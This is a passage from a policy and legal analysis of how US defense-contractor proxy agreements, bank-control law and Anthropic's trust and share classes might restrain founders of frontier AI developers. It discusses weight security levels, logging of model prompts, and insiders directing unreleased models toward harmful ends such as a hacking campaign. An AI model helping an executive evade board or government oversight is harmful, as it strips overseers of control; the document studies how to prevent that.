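But officials would have indirect ways to apply pressure. A proxy holder has to stay eligible for a clearance, and after *Egan*, courts are reluctant to question the government's reasons for withdrawing one. DCSA could also reject nominees until it got a more agreeable one. If the Defense Department wanted Calder to drop a ban on using its models for domestic surveillance, it could tell the proxy holders that the national interest required it. They could refuse, but they would be defying the department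 that interprets their agreement.

Forethought sees a developer's ability to refuse the government as a safeguard. It recommends contracts that give both sides bargaining power, including the power to veto especially dangerous projects, and notes that a government cannot change a developer's terms of service on its own. The Defense Department, which has already clashed with Anthropic, would be a large customer of Calder's as well as its overseer. If proxies the department had approved controlled Calder's votes, it would have vetted the people it was negotiating with.

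A proxy agreement could make it harder for a founder to capture the company and easier for officials to do so. Whether that is an improvement depends on who the founder is and who holds office, and the agreement would remain in force after judgments about them became outdated. Under the template, only DCSA can end the agreement, and after five years it continues in 30-day periods until the parties agree on a replacement.

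### Consent and compulsion

Leonardo signed its agreement so that its subsidiary could keep its clearance, and it therefore has little basis for a challenge in court. Calder's founder would have much stronger grounds because she would be obeying an order.

A founder challenging the loss of her control would probably begin with the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. She would keep her shares and any dividends, so a court would probably apply the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), a Supreme Court case about building over a New York railway station. The test considers the economic effect on the owner, her reasonable expectations when she invested, and the character of the government's action. She could argue that control is worth a great deal and that the government handed hers to people it had approved. The government would answer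 that it left her the economic value of the company. She might also invoke *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Court treated a California rule letting union organizers enter farms as a taking without any balancing, but that case was about physical entry to land and fits voting rights poorly. Even if she won, the usual remedy is money, so a takings claim could make the law very expensive without blocking it.

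Due process would entitle her to a hearing but wouldn't guarantee that she wins. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed President Obama's order that a Chinese-owned company give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it, and a chance to respond. Foreign owners therefore have procedural rights when the government orders them to give up property they have already acquired, and an American founder could expect at least as much. If Congress named Calder in the statute, she could also argue that lawmakers were punishing her without a trial, which the Constitution forbids.

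The outcome of a free-speech claim is harder to predict. Some federal courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, but whether that protection extends to model weights is unsettled. A law about who may vote shares looks like ordinary business regulation, so the founder would have trouble portraying it as censorship. Her claim would be much stronger if officials used the proxy holders to change Calder's models' output about politics. The template's vague duty to the national interest would then hurt the government's case by making such interference easy to imagine.

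State corporate law would be a serious obstacle for an agency acting alone. States charter companies, and in Delaware, where many large ones incorporate, directors run the business and owe duties to the company and its stockholders. The proxy template puts the national interest above those duties, which is easier to defend when the owner has agreed. DCSA could not impose this on Calder by itself. The president probably couldn't either, since in *Youngstown* (1952) the Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because he had no authority from Congress or the Constitution. But a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could mostly remove this obstacle. Calder's minority investors would still have a grievance, because they would have bought into a company that the founder controlled, whereas the public shareholders of Leonardo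 DRS can read its agreement before they buy.

### What independent directors could do

Defenders of the comparison can reply that the owner's nationality matters less than it seems. Outside directors monitor conduct, and they are responsible for responding to an executive who hides a project from the board, whether that executive is American or foreign. The directive in the eCFR already lists oversight by independent board members as a remedy for foreign influence that does not come from ownership, and Forethought recommends strong, independent boards at AI developers.

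This reply is right that a board the founder cannot replace would have authority over her. It could order audits, block a deal or fire her. If she needed its approval to get a private copy of a model without safeguards, it could refuse. But it would have trouble knowing when to act. The template requires proxy holders to meet only four times a year and to attend at least half of the official meetings, which may be enough for a radar company whose secrets change slowly. An executive directing thousands of AI systems could do a lot between meetings, and if she had already replaced most of her engineers with them, few people would be left to warn the board.

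Directors might also find that legal authority is not enough to control the company. OpenAI's board, most of whose members were independent, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. The case is only a rough guide, since the directors gave little public explanation and had no government agency behind them. But if staff and investors will follow a founder elsewhere, she has a kind of control that a proxy agreement does not transfer.

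Better information would help more than further restrictions on the founder's shares. Forethought suggests giving a developer's board the same access to powerful models as its executives, and keeping logs of how people use them. It also recommends security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders, such as requiring several people to approve access to a model without safeguards. It proposes that AI systems refuse to help executives undermine the board's oversight. An agreement with terms like these could limit what Calder's founder does at work. It would borrow outside directors from FOCI practice but have little to do with her shares.

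### Banks and their American owners

Banking may offer a better precedent for restraining domestic owners. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone seeking control of an insured bank, including an American citizen, must notify the federal regulator in advance. Control includes the power to vote 25 percent of any class of voting shares, and regulators presume it at lower levels in some cases. They can refuse a buyer because of his finances, competence, experience or integrity. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 imposes similar checks on companies that control banks and limits what other businesses they may own. Some investors with large stakes promise the Federal Reserve that they will not try to influence management, which effectively insulates the bank from those owners.

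Regulators can also act against someone who already controls a bank. They may remove an officer, or bar a controlling stockholder from voting for directors, if they show misconduct, a resulting harm or improper benefit, and a culpable state of mind such as personal dishonesty. The person can demand a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court. For Calder, this model is more useful than the proxy template in one respect, because regulators can act against both the executive and the owner in the same proceeding, and judges have the final review.

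So US law can restrict control of a private company by citizens as well as foreigners. The comparison with banks is weaker on consent, however. Banks receive deposit insurance and access to the Federal Reserve, and people who buy them know they will be regulated. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected a takings claim over a bank that regulators had closed, reasoning that the stockholders had chosen a heavily regulated industry and could not reasonably expect compensation. Calder's founder made no such bargain when she built her company. Congress could weaken her argument by offering developers something valuable in return for accepting new rules, or by applying the rules only to future purchases of control, though the second option would leave existing founders unrestricted.

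Bank regulators also have a clearer idea of harm. They look for loan losses, missing capital and self-dealing, and they have many failed banks to learn from. An official who wanted to bar Calder's founder from voting would have to show that she had misused a model or was about to, and there is no agreed measure for that. Requiring proof of past misconduct would also remove the main advantage of FOCI review, which is that officials can act before an owner uses their power.

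### Dividing the power of approval

The danger from officials might shrink if no single department could approve the proxy holders. Forethought similarly proposes putting a centralized government AI project under several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts. Congress could create a bipartisan, Senate-confirmed panel to choose the proxy holders from among nominees. It could not give one of its own committees a veto, because the Supreme Court struck down such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The president might also be able to dismiss members of a panel inside the executive branch, because a series of Supreme Court decisions since 2020 has expanded the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

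A court could approve Calder's proxy holders after hearing from the founder and the government, and only a court could remove them. Judges are harder to dismiss than executive officials, so neither the president nor the founder could easily fill the board with loyalists. Bankruptcy courts already oversee trustees who run companies, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a special court appointed prosecutors to investigate senior officials.

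Splitting the appointments would achieve little if the Defense Department kept its other powers. Congress would also have to let a court decide disputes about the national interest, and protect a proxy holder from losing his seat because an agency had withdrawn his clearance. That protection would require either departing from the deference courts have shown since *Egan* or dropping the clearance requirement for directors who handle no government secrets. Dropping the requirement seems more sensible for Calder, which has no such secrets. The drawback is that a founder or an administration could litigate for months over a single board seat while the company kept training models.

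## Company filings: who controls frontier AI developers

Calder's founder is easy to single out because she holds most of the votes and runs the company. At real AI developers, the votes, the profits and the chief executive's job often belong to different people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separated them further than most. An outside trust chooses the majority of its board, an arrangement much like the ownership insulation used for classified defense work, but without the government's involvement.

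### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. The full prospectus became public on October 26, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes the five classes of common stock in the prospectus.

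| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
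| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, the Class F share has no fixed number of votes, and the company recalculates its weight for each vote.

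Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can usually decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the votes of three other members. One could be his sister Daniela, the company's president and board chair. If the members cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

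The founders also own Class A shares, which they can vote separately. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding at about 3.2 percent of Class A after the offering, or 1.6 percent of the total vote. If all seven voted the same way, they would control about 61 percent of the general vote.

Founder control of Anthropic can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Another 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. Class A holders would then decide general matters, and the trust would keep its own rights. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a defense against hostile takeovers. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* compares this arrangement to US Senate elections.

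*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Unlike a proxy agreement, which insulates a company from its owner, the Class F share insulates the people who run Anthropic from its other owners. That could help the founders refuse investors who want a dangerous model released early, but it also means that investors cannot outvote the founders if the founders themselves make dangerous decisions.

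### What the trust can do

The trust is the part of Anthropic's structure that could restrain the founders. Anthropic created it in 2023. According to the lawyers who drafted it, the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a group of experts to gain the right, over time, to elect most of the board (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company.

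Anthropic chose the five original trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Two of the original five soon left. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, Jason Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the RAND Corporation's policy work, and Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the government's AI Safety Institute. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported in July 2026 that Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, would serve with Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and the fifth seat was still empty.

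These trustees look about as independent as DCSA could want, and none of them needs Anthropic's money. But they are further removed from the business than proxy holders, who sit on the board. The trust does not run the company or set its strategy. It cannot fire the chief executive, but it can remove directors who refuse to fire him and elect others who will. To use that power well, the trustees would need to find out what was happening inside the company, and a founder with something to hide would not tell them.

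The directors they elect can have a financial interest in the company. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix whom the trust appointed in 2025, is Anthropic's lead independent director. He has 9,410 shares through restricted stock units, and a charitable fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. Such holdings are normal at a public company, where investors like directors to own shares. DCSA would probably reject him as an outside director, because it does not allow candidates to have such ties.

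The independent trust's power also had the side effect of making it easier to give a founder a role in choosing directors. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, elects most of its directors, and controlled companies do not need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on that committee.

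### Who can overrule the trust

Before the stock market listing, the main worry was investors' power over Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a Harvard Law paper that read the pre-listing terms similarly and found that a large enough supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

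The prospectus seems to have shifted this power toward insiders. After a close reading, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI companies, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The Class F share is evidently not enough by itself. The employees probably vote through Class E, which carries no economic rights and can be voted on only a few matters. Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, but does not give the majorities required.

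Those conditions matter because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, whose law would otherwise protect the trust fairly well. A company's board must normally propose any change to its charter, and the trust elects most of Anthropic's board. A class of shares also normally gets a separate vote on changes that would harm its rights, so the trust could block such a change to its own share. If the founders and employees can act without the trustees' consent, Anthropic must have written a way around these protections into its documents.

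If Anthropic's trustees concluded that the chief executive was secretly using an unreleased model for his own ends, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new majority could fire him. To overrule the trust, he would need at least three other founders to vote the Class F share his way, and would then have to persuade enough employees. OpenAI's staff backed Sam Altman when its board fired him. Anthropic's employees might be more suspicious of a founder, since many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. But their shares would also give them a reason to avoid a long leadership fight.

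The trust therefore protects best against one founder acting alone, or against outside investors who want the company to drop its mission. It protects much less against founders who agree with each other and have their staff's support. If AI systems did most of the engineering, as in Forethought's scenarios, the founders might also need the agreement of fewer employees.

Anthropic has a weaker safeguard in case the trust fails. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated mission. They would still have this duty even if someone with no commitment to that mission obtained the Class T share. But Delaware lets only stockholders with a minimum holding sue to enforce the duty, so neither DCSA nor a member of the public harmed by a founder's misuse of Claude could do so.

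### The trust beside a proxy agreement

Anthropic's trust and DCSA's proxy agreement both give people with no stake in the profits a say in who runs the company. The table compares them, using the 2023 rules for how trustees are chosen and how long they serve.

| Question | Anthropic's trust | Proxy agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the holders? | Anthropic chose the first trustees; trustees elect their successors | The owner picks the first proxy holders; the remaining ones nominate successors; DCSA must approve them all |
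| Who can remove them? | Other trustees can decline to re-elect them after a one-year term | The owner, for gross negligence or willful misconduct, or for breach with DCSA's permission |
| What do they control? | A majority of board seats | The owner's votes, apart from a few major decisions |
| Whom must they serve? | Anthropic's public benefit mission, balanced against stockholders' interests | The US national interest, then the company and its shareholders |
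| Do they need clearances? | Anthropic describes no such requirement | Yes, at the same level as the company |
| Is the government a party? | No | Yes, the Defense Department |
| What happens after a breach? | The company or certain long-term stockholders can enforce the trust | DCSA can add restrictions or invalidate the company's clearance |
| Who can end it? | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Only DCSA |

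The entry on enforcement comes from an account of the trust agreement quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, another LessWrong post. Its author first worried that enforcement by stockholders was a loophole, then heard from an independent person that it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. The author also complains that the trust had not yet filled a vacant board seat. Proxy holders who neglected their duties would have to explain themselves to DCSA at the annual meeting, but the trustees have no comparable supervisor.

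Anthropic's trust is weaker insulation than it looks, because the people it restrains created it and can apparently change it if their employees agree. Leonardo, the Italian owner of Leonardo DRS, cannot change its proxy agreement that way. The trust does avoid a serious weakness of the proxy agreement imagined for Calder. Because the government is not a party to the trust, a president could not use DCSA's powers over appointments to influence the trustees.

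The listing also weakens the objection that nobody would invest in an insulated AI developer because they could not choose its board. *Anthropic IPO*, a consumer guide to the offering, gives a price of $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and a total of more than $81 billion. Investors knew that they could not elect most of the board, and that they could not elect the rest against the founders' wishes. They did not insist on control, though they might have been less willing to invest if government-approved strangers had held those powers.

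### OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alphabet

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and reorganized its business in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising will have changed these shares, but the foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them, regardless of the size of its stake.

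The foundation's directors choose their own successors, so no outsider can vote them out. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. Sam Altman was on both boards and ran the company but received no shares in the restructuring, so a measure that separated owners from their votes would take nothing from him.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has made formal commitments to public officials. State attorneys general oversee charities, and Gioino notes that OpenAI reached an agreement with them in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments that a safety committee of the foundation could halt the release of a model, and that OpenAI would give them advance notice of major changes in governance. This is closer to a FOCI agreement than anything at Anthropic, since the government has terms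 it can try to enforce. But the attorneys general have this authority because the nonprofit is a charity, so it would not extend to an ordinary company such as Meta.

Control is much simpler at xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later listed its own shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Anthropic's seven-way arrangement with SpaceX's offering, which concentrated power in Musk. He is also SpaceX's chief executive, so he closely resembles Calder's founder. No separate trust or foundation chooses SpaceX's directors.

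Mark Zuckerberg has a similar position at Meta. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and gave him about 61 percent of the votes in 2025, although he owned around 13 percent of the company. Anthropic's seven founders could together cast roughly the same share of votes if they all agreed, but Zuckerberg doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes such share structures as common in the technology industry and a protection against shareholder pressure.

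Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone. Both sit on the board, while Sundar Pichai runs the company. Officials who wanted to insulate Google's AI work from the people who control the company would have to decide whether to treat Page and Brin as a group, and what to do about Pichai, who has few votes but much more day-to-day authority over the models than either founder.

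### Foreign money and the votes it carries

Foreign investors have put billions of dollars into these companies. In September 2025, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation from a group that included the Qatar Investment Authority, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reported. Anthropic did not announce how much each investor bought, but the entire round came to about 7 percent of the company. If a single foreign fund had bought all of it and held 7 percent of Class A today, it would have less than 4 percent of the general vote and no say over the trust's directors.

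Other Gulf money came through the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's former stake in Anthropic at roughly 8 percent. The bankruptcy estate sold that stake to institutional buyers in 2024. The largest buyer in the first sale, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to pay about $500 million for shares that carried no votes at the time. MGX, another Abu Dhabi investor, joined a later funding round. The South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix have also invested, according to Augment, and any Class N shares they hold would have no general vote.

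OpenAI has a larger foreign shareholder in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that owned about 11 percent of it at the end of 2025. MGX also has a smaller stake, whose exact size is not public. Neither can elect a director, because the foundation appoints all the directors. xAI's investors before the merger included MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company that put in $3 billion. Humain's investment became SpaceX stock, and at the merger's valuation it would have been well under 1 percent of the combined company. Foreign funds also own ordinary shares in Meta and Alphabet, where the founders can outvote them.

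Foreign investors can have influence even with small voting stakes. A fund that pays for one round of computing can make its funding for the next round conditional on a favor, such as building a data center in its country. Dario Amodei raised this problem in a memo to staff in July 2025, when Anthropic was considering Gulf investment. He wanted purely financial investors but acknowledged that the prospect of more money could give them soft power. FOCI review is well suited to this concern because it covers more than share ownership.

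### What the ordinary measures would change

If Anthropic set up a subsidiary for classified work and applied for a facility clearance, DCSA would trace the subsidiary's ownership up to the parent and ask about the Qatari, Emirati and Singaporean funds. If none of the funds could put anyone on the board, a board resolution would probably be enough. A resolution would probably also be enough for SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, unless SoftBank's contracts gave it more power than its shares do. A foreign investor with a right to a board seat would need at least a security control agreement.

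All of this would be worth doing, but Anthropic's founders would still hold the Class F share, OpenAI's foundation would keep its power of appointment, and Zuckerberg would keep his votes at Meta. DCSA would have done its job properly, because none of these powers is in foreign hands.

If one of Anthropic's seven founders were not a US citizen, DCSA would have to treat that person as a foreign interest with one vote in seven on the controlling share. That founder might resolve the problem by giving up the vote or staying out of decisions about classified work. The other six would then have slightly more power.

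The clearance system already allows founders to hold strong control over contractors. SpaceX, which Musk controls, launches intelligence satellites for the US government. Palantir, a data company with extensive classified work, has special founder shares. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relays a report that Anthropic copied this arrangement. An AI developer with a founder whom nobody can outvote could therefore hold a facility clearance and have a spotless record with DCSA.

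If Congress extended the rules to domestic controllers, a proxy agreement could transfer the special voting power of Anthropic's founders without affecting their wealth, because that power is in a single share with no economic value. But the new proxy holders would have only half of the general vote, and the trust would still elect most of the directors. Congress would have to decide whether to leave the trust in place, replace the trustees or give them the Class F share too. The founders would keep their personal shares and, unless the board fired them, their jobs.

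The defense rules would be harder to apply to OpenAI, because no owner could sign over the votes that control the company. Congress would have to change who sits on the foundation's board, and so intervene in a charity rather than separate an investor from its shares. At Meta and SpaceX, officials could take away the votes of each company's dominant shareholder, but he would still be chief executive. A law based on ownership would therefore need a different remedy for almost every developer, and each company could change its structure again while Congress was drafting the law.

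## Technical evidence: the product is the sensitive asset

A law that took votes away from an AI developer's controller would also have to decide what to keep out of the controller's reach. This is easy at Harrow Signal, the imaginary radar maker, but much harder at Calder, the imaginary AI developer, because the model Calder sells is also what its founder could misuse.

### Why a classified program is easy to fence

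Harrow's drawings for the Air Force carry classification markings, so employees can tell that they are classified. The company keeps a list of the people who may see them, all of whom have clearances and need the information for their work. They work in rooms that other staff cannot enter, on a network with no connection to the rest of the company. The finished parts go to one customer, which also decided what was secret.

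The government requires some intelligence material to be kept in a secure room called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, uses its design. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, interlocking doors stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague, and shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out.

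An inspector can check these features against each other, for example by comparing the staff list with the door log. They also interfere little with the owner's business. Lindqvist, Harrow's Swedish parent, can sell civilian radar in Europe without seeing an Air Force drawing. The separation is never perfect, because engineers remember ideas from secret work, but the civilian business doesn't depend on what is in the rooms.

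### What is sensitive at an AI developer

Officials would probably start with Calder's model weights. These are large files, and Calder can keep them on a limited number of guarded servers.

Training methods are harder to isolate. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found that a company cannot gather its methods in one place because they exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. They are also very valuable, since for language models tested from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, three years of new methods would cut the computing needed by a factor of more than 20, so a rival who learned Calder's methods might not need to steal its weights.

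In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the complaint alleges that executives discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with the government there. The accusation is unproven, but it illustrates how someone could steal a training method by recording a conversation, without obtaining any model weights.

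Calder would also have to protect its unreleased models, which are typically more capable and less restricted than public ones. It would have to protect its safety test results too, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may produce instructions for making one.

The model's outputs are sensitive too. Thiergart and colleagues include them among a developer's critical assets because a rival could use them to train an imitation. Calder's customers pay for these outputs, so Calder has to sell part of its sensitive asset to do business, unlike Harrow, which does not sell copies of its secret drawings. TikTok's recommendation algorithm raises a similar difficulty because it is both a guarded secret and central to the service.

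### The path of one set of weights

Suppose Calder trains a new model. Thousands of chips adjust its weights for weeks or months, and the system saves copies along the way. The engineers who run the training can access these copies, and so can the software they use.

The weights then go to researchers, who adjust them further, study how the model works inside, and test it for dangerous abilities. Much of this work requires direct access to the weights.

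Next, Calder's staff start using the model to write code and run experiments, perhaps long before any customer hears of it. At this stage, the founder can give the model orders that nobody outside the company will see.

When Calder opens the model to the public, it puts copies on servers that may belong to a cloud company. Customers send requests and receive answers but not the weights, though a few large customers may run a copy on their own machines. Calder could also publish the weights, but developers lose control of a model once they do, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

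A barrier could go in at least two places along this path. Thiergart and colleagues put an inner one around the machines that handle the weights directly, a group they call a weight enclave. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data slows theft of the weights. In a hypothetical case, copying two terabytes of weights through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. The limit does little to protect training methods, which someone could explain in a phone call.

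The outer fence surrounds a larger network where staff develop, train and use models. This network has no connection to the outside world, so a model that serves customers over the internet cannot stay inside it. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal work than for sale.

Calder depends on its customers for revenue. It could keep one copy of the weights inside the fence and serve the public from another, but the fence would protect only one of two identical copies. Or it could sell a weaker model and keep its best one inside. That would protect the best model from theft, but it would also give a few insiders the exclusive access that Forethought worries about.

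### What would be left for the owner to decide

The figures in this table are invented. They compare what each owner would still control if officials fenced off everything sensitive.

| | Harrow Signal | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million | $8 billion |
| Revenue inside the fence | $150 million (30%), from classified contracts | $7.6 billion (95%), from one family of models |
| Revenue outside | $350 million | $400 million |
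| What the owner could still direct | Civilian radar, including its prices, factories, research and foreign sales | Consulting and training courses |

Lindqvist would still have a say in most of Harrow's business. Calder's founder would be left with only a consulting firm, which also depends on the model because its consultants teach customers how to use it.

A wide fence would take nearly the whole company away from Calder's founder. Officials could instead draw it around the weights alone, but she would then lose her password and keep almost all her power. She could still choose what to train the next model to do, when to release it, what to charge, and which employees may use a version without safeguards. If she wanted the model to plan a hacking campaign, she could tell an employee with access to ask it.

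The FOCI rules can cover a company that does only classified work. If Harrow earned all its revenue from classified contracts, Lindqvist could sign a proxy agreement and still collect the profits. So a developer's lack of separate parts doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison, but it rules out the milder measures and pushes officials toward the harshest ones.

Proxy holders would also have a much bigger job at Calder. If Harrow did only classified work, the government would decide what to build, and the proxy holders would make sure the company built it properly. At Calder, they would have to choose products for banks and hospitals, set prices, and bet billions of dollars on research.

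### How well developers protect their weights

The usual scale for this is RAND's five security levels, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in a 2024 report. That report covers 38 distinct lines of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees, and level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

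Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company yet met level 3. Developers have improved since then. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model under an internal standard called ASL-3. It described the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers, but said the first version would almost certainly have flaws.

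Apart from such announcements, the evidence consists mainly of estimates. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Neither estimate is an audit, but both indicate that the companies are not ready to withstand a determined state.

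Thiergart and colleagues, of the SL5 Task Force, want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force is a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from the leading developers. Protecting training methods to a similar standard would be even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cleared staff, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters among the measures at the top level. Nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts they consulted, about 20 at the main workshop, mostly accepted that such measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the benefits were worth it.

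This research is useful to someone designing insulation, but it focuses on stopping spies and thieves. Under the draft standard, the company decides which models need level 5 protection. Its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure rooms, and its own vetting program replaces government clearances. At Harrow, the government makes those decisions. Calder's founder could decide that a model did not need protection, or replace a security officer who disagreed with her.

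The draft also requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights. That would stop a lone engineer but not a founder who could appoint both people. Calder could fully meet level 5 and still be entirely under its founder's control.

Government involvement might change this. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, and in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. If officials controlled the safeguards, the founder could not bypass them at will, but the officials could, and Forethought's list of suspects includes some officials too.

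### Foreign-national staff

Harrow's agreement with DCSA includes a technology control plan, which limits what foreign employees and visitors may see. Companies that do no classified work use such plans too, because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality and may require a license.

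Harrow's plan mostly controls access to buildings and files. A Swedish engineer can work on civilian radar in one building and stay out of another. Calder would have more trouble, because a plan that kept every foreign national away from unreleased models could remove many of the people who build them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are now US citizens and need no license. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting two Anthropic models briefly kept the company's own foreign staff away from them.

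Just Security proposes vetting people according to what they can access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and hacking would also face questions about their travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the closest scrutiny.

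The plan would also need different monitoring. Most companies record who opened which file, but an internal model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log users' prompts and the model's outputs.

Some obstacles would remain. California, where most leading developers are headquartered, requires employers to tell applicants about certain outside background investigations and let them request a copy of the report, which is awkward when the report concerns counterintelligence. Chinese nationals have no license exception comparable to those for citizens of partner countries. Weapons technology has its own export rules, under which the policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals altogether. Just Security would bar Chinese nationals from certain weapons tests but not from models in general.

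The worry about staff is based on real cases. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that a former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. But a technology control plan restricts access by nationality, so Calder's founder, who is American, could read every test result and use every unreleased model without a license.

Two parts of the plan would cover her if a law extended them to citizens. Vetting by level of access would put her in the top group, and a log of requests to the model would include hers. The log would help only if someone she could not fire read it.

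### A real enclave: models on classified networks

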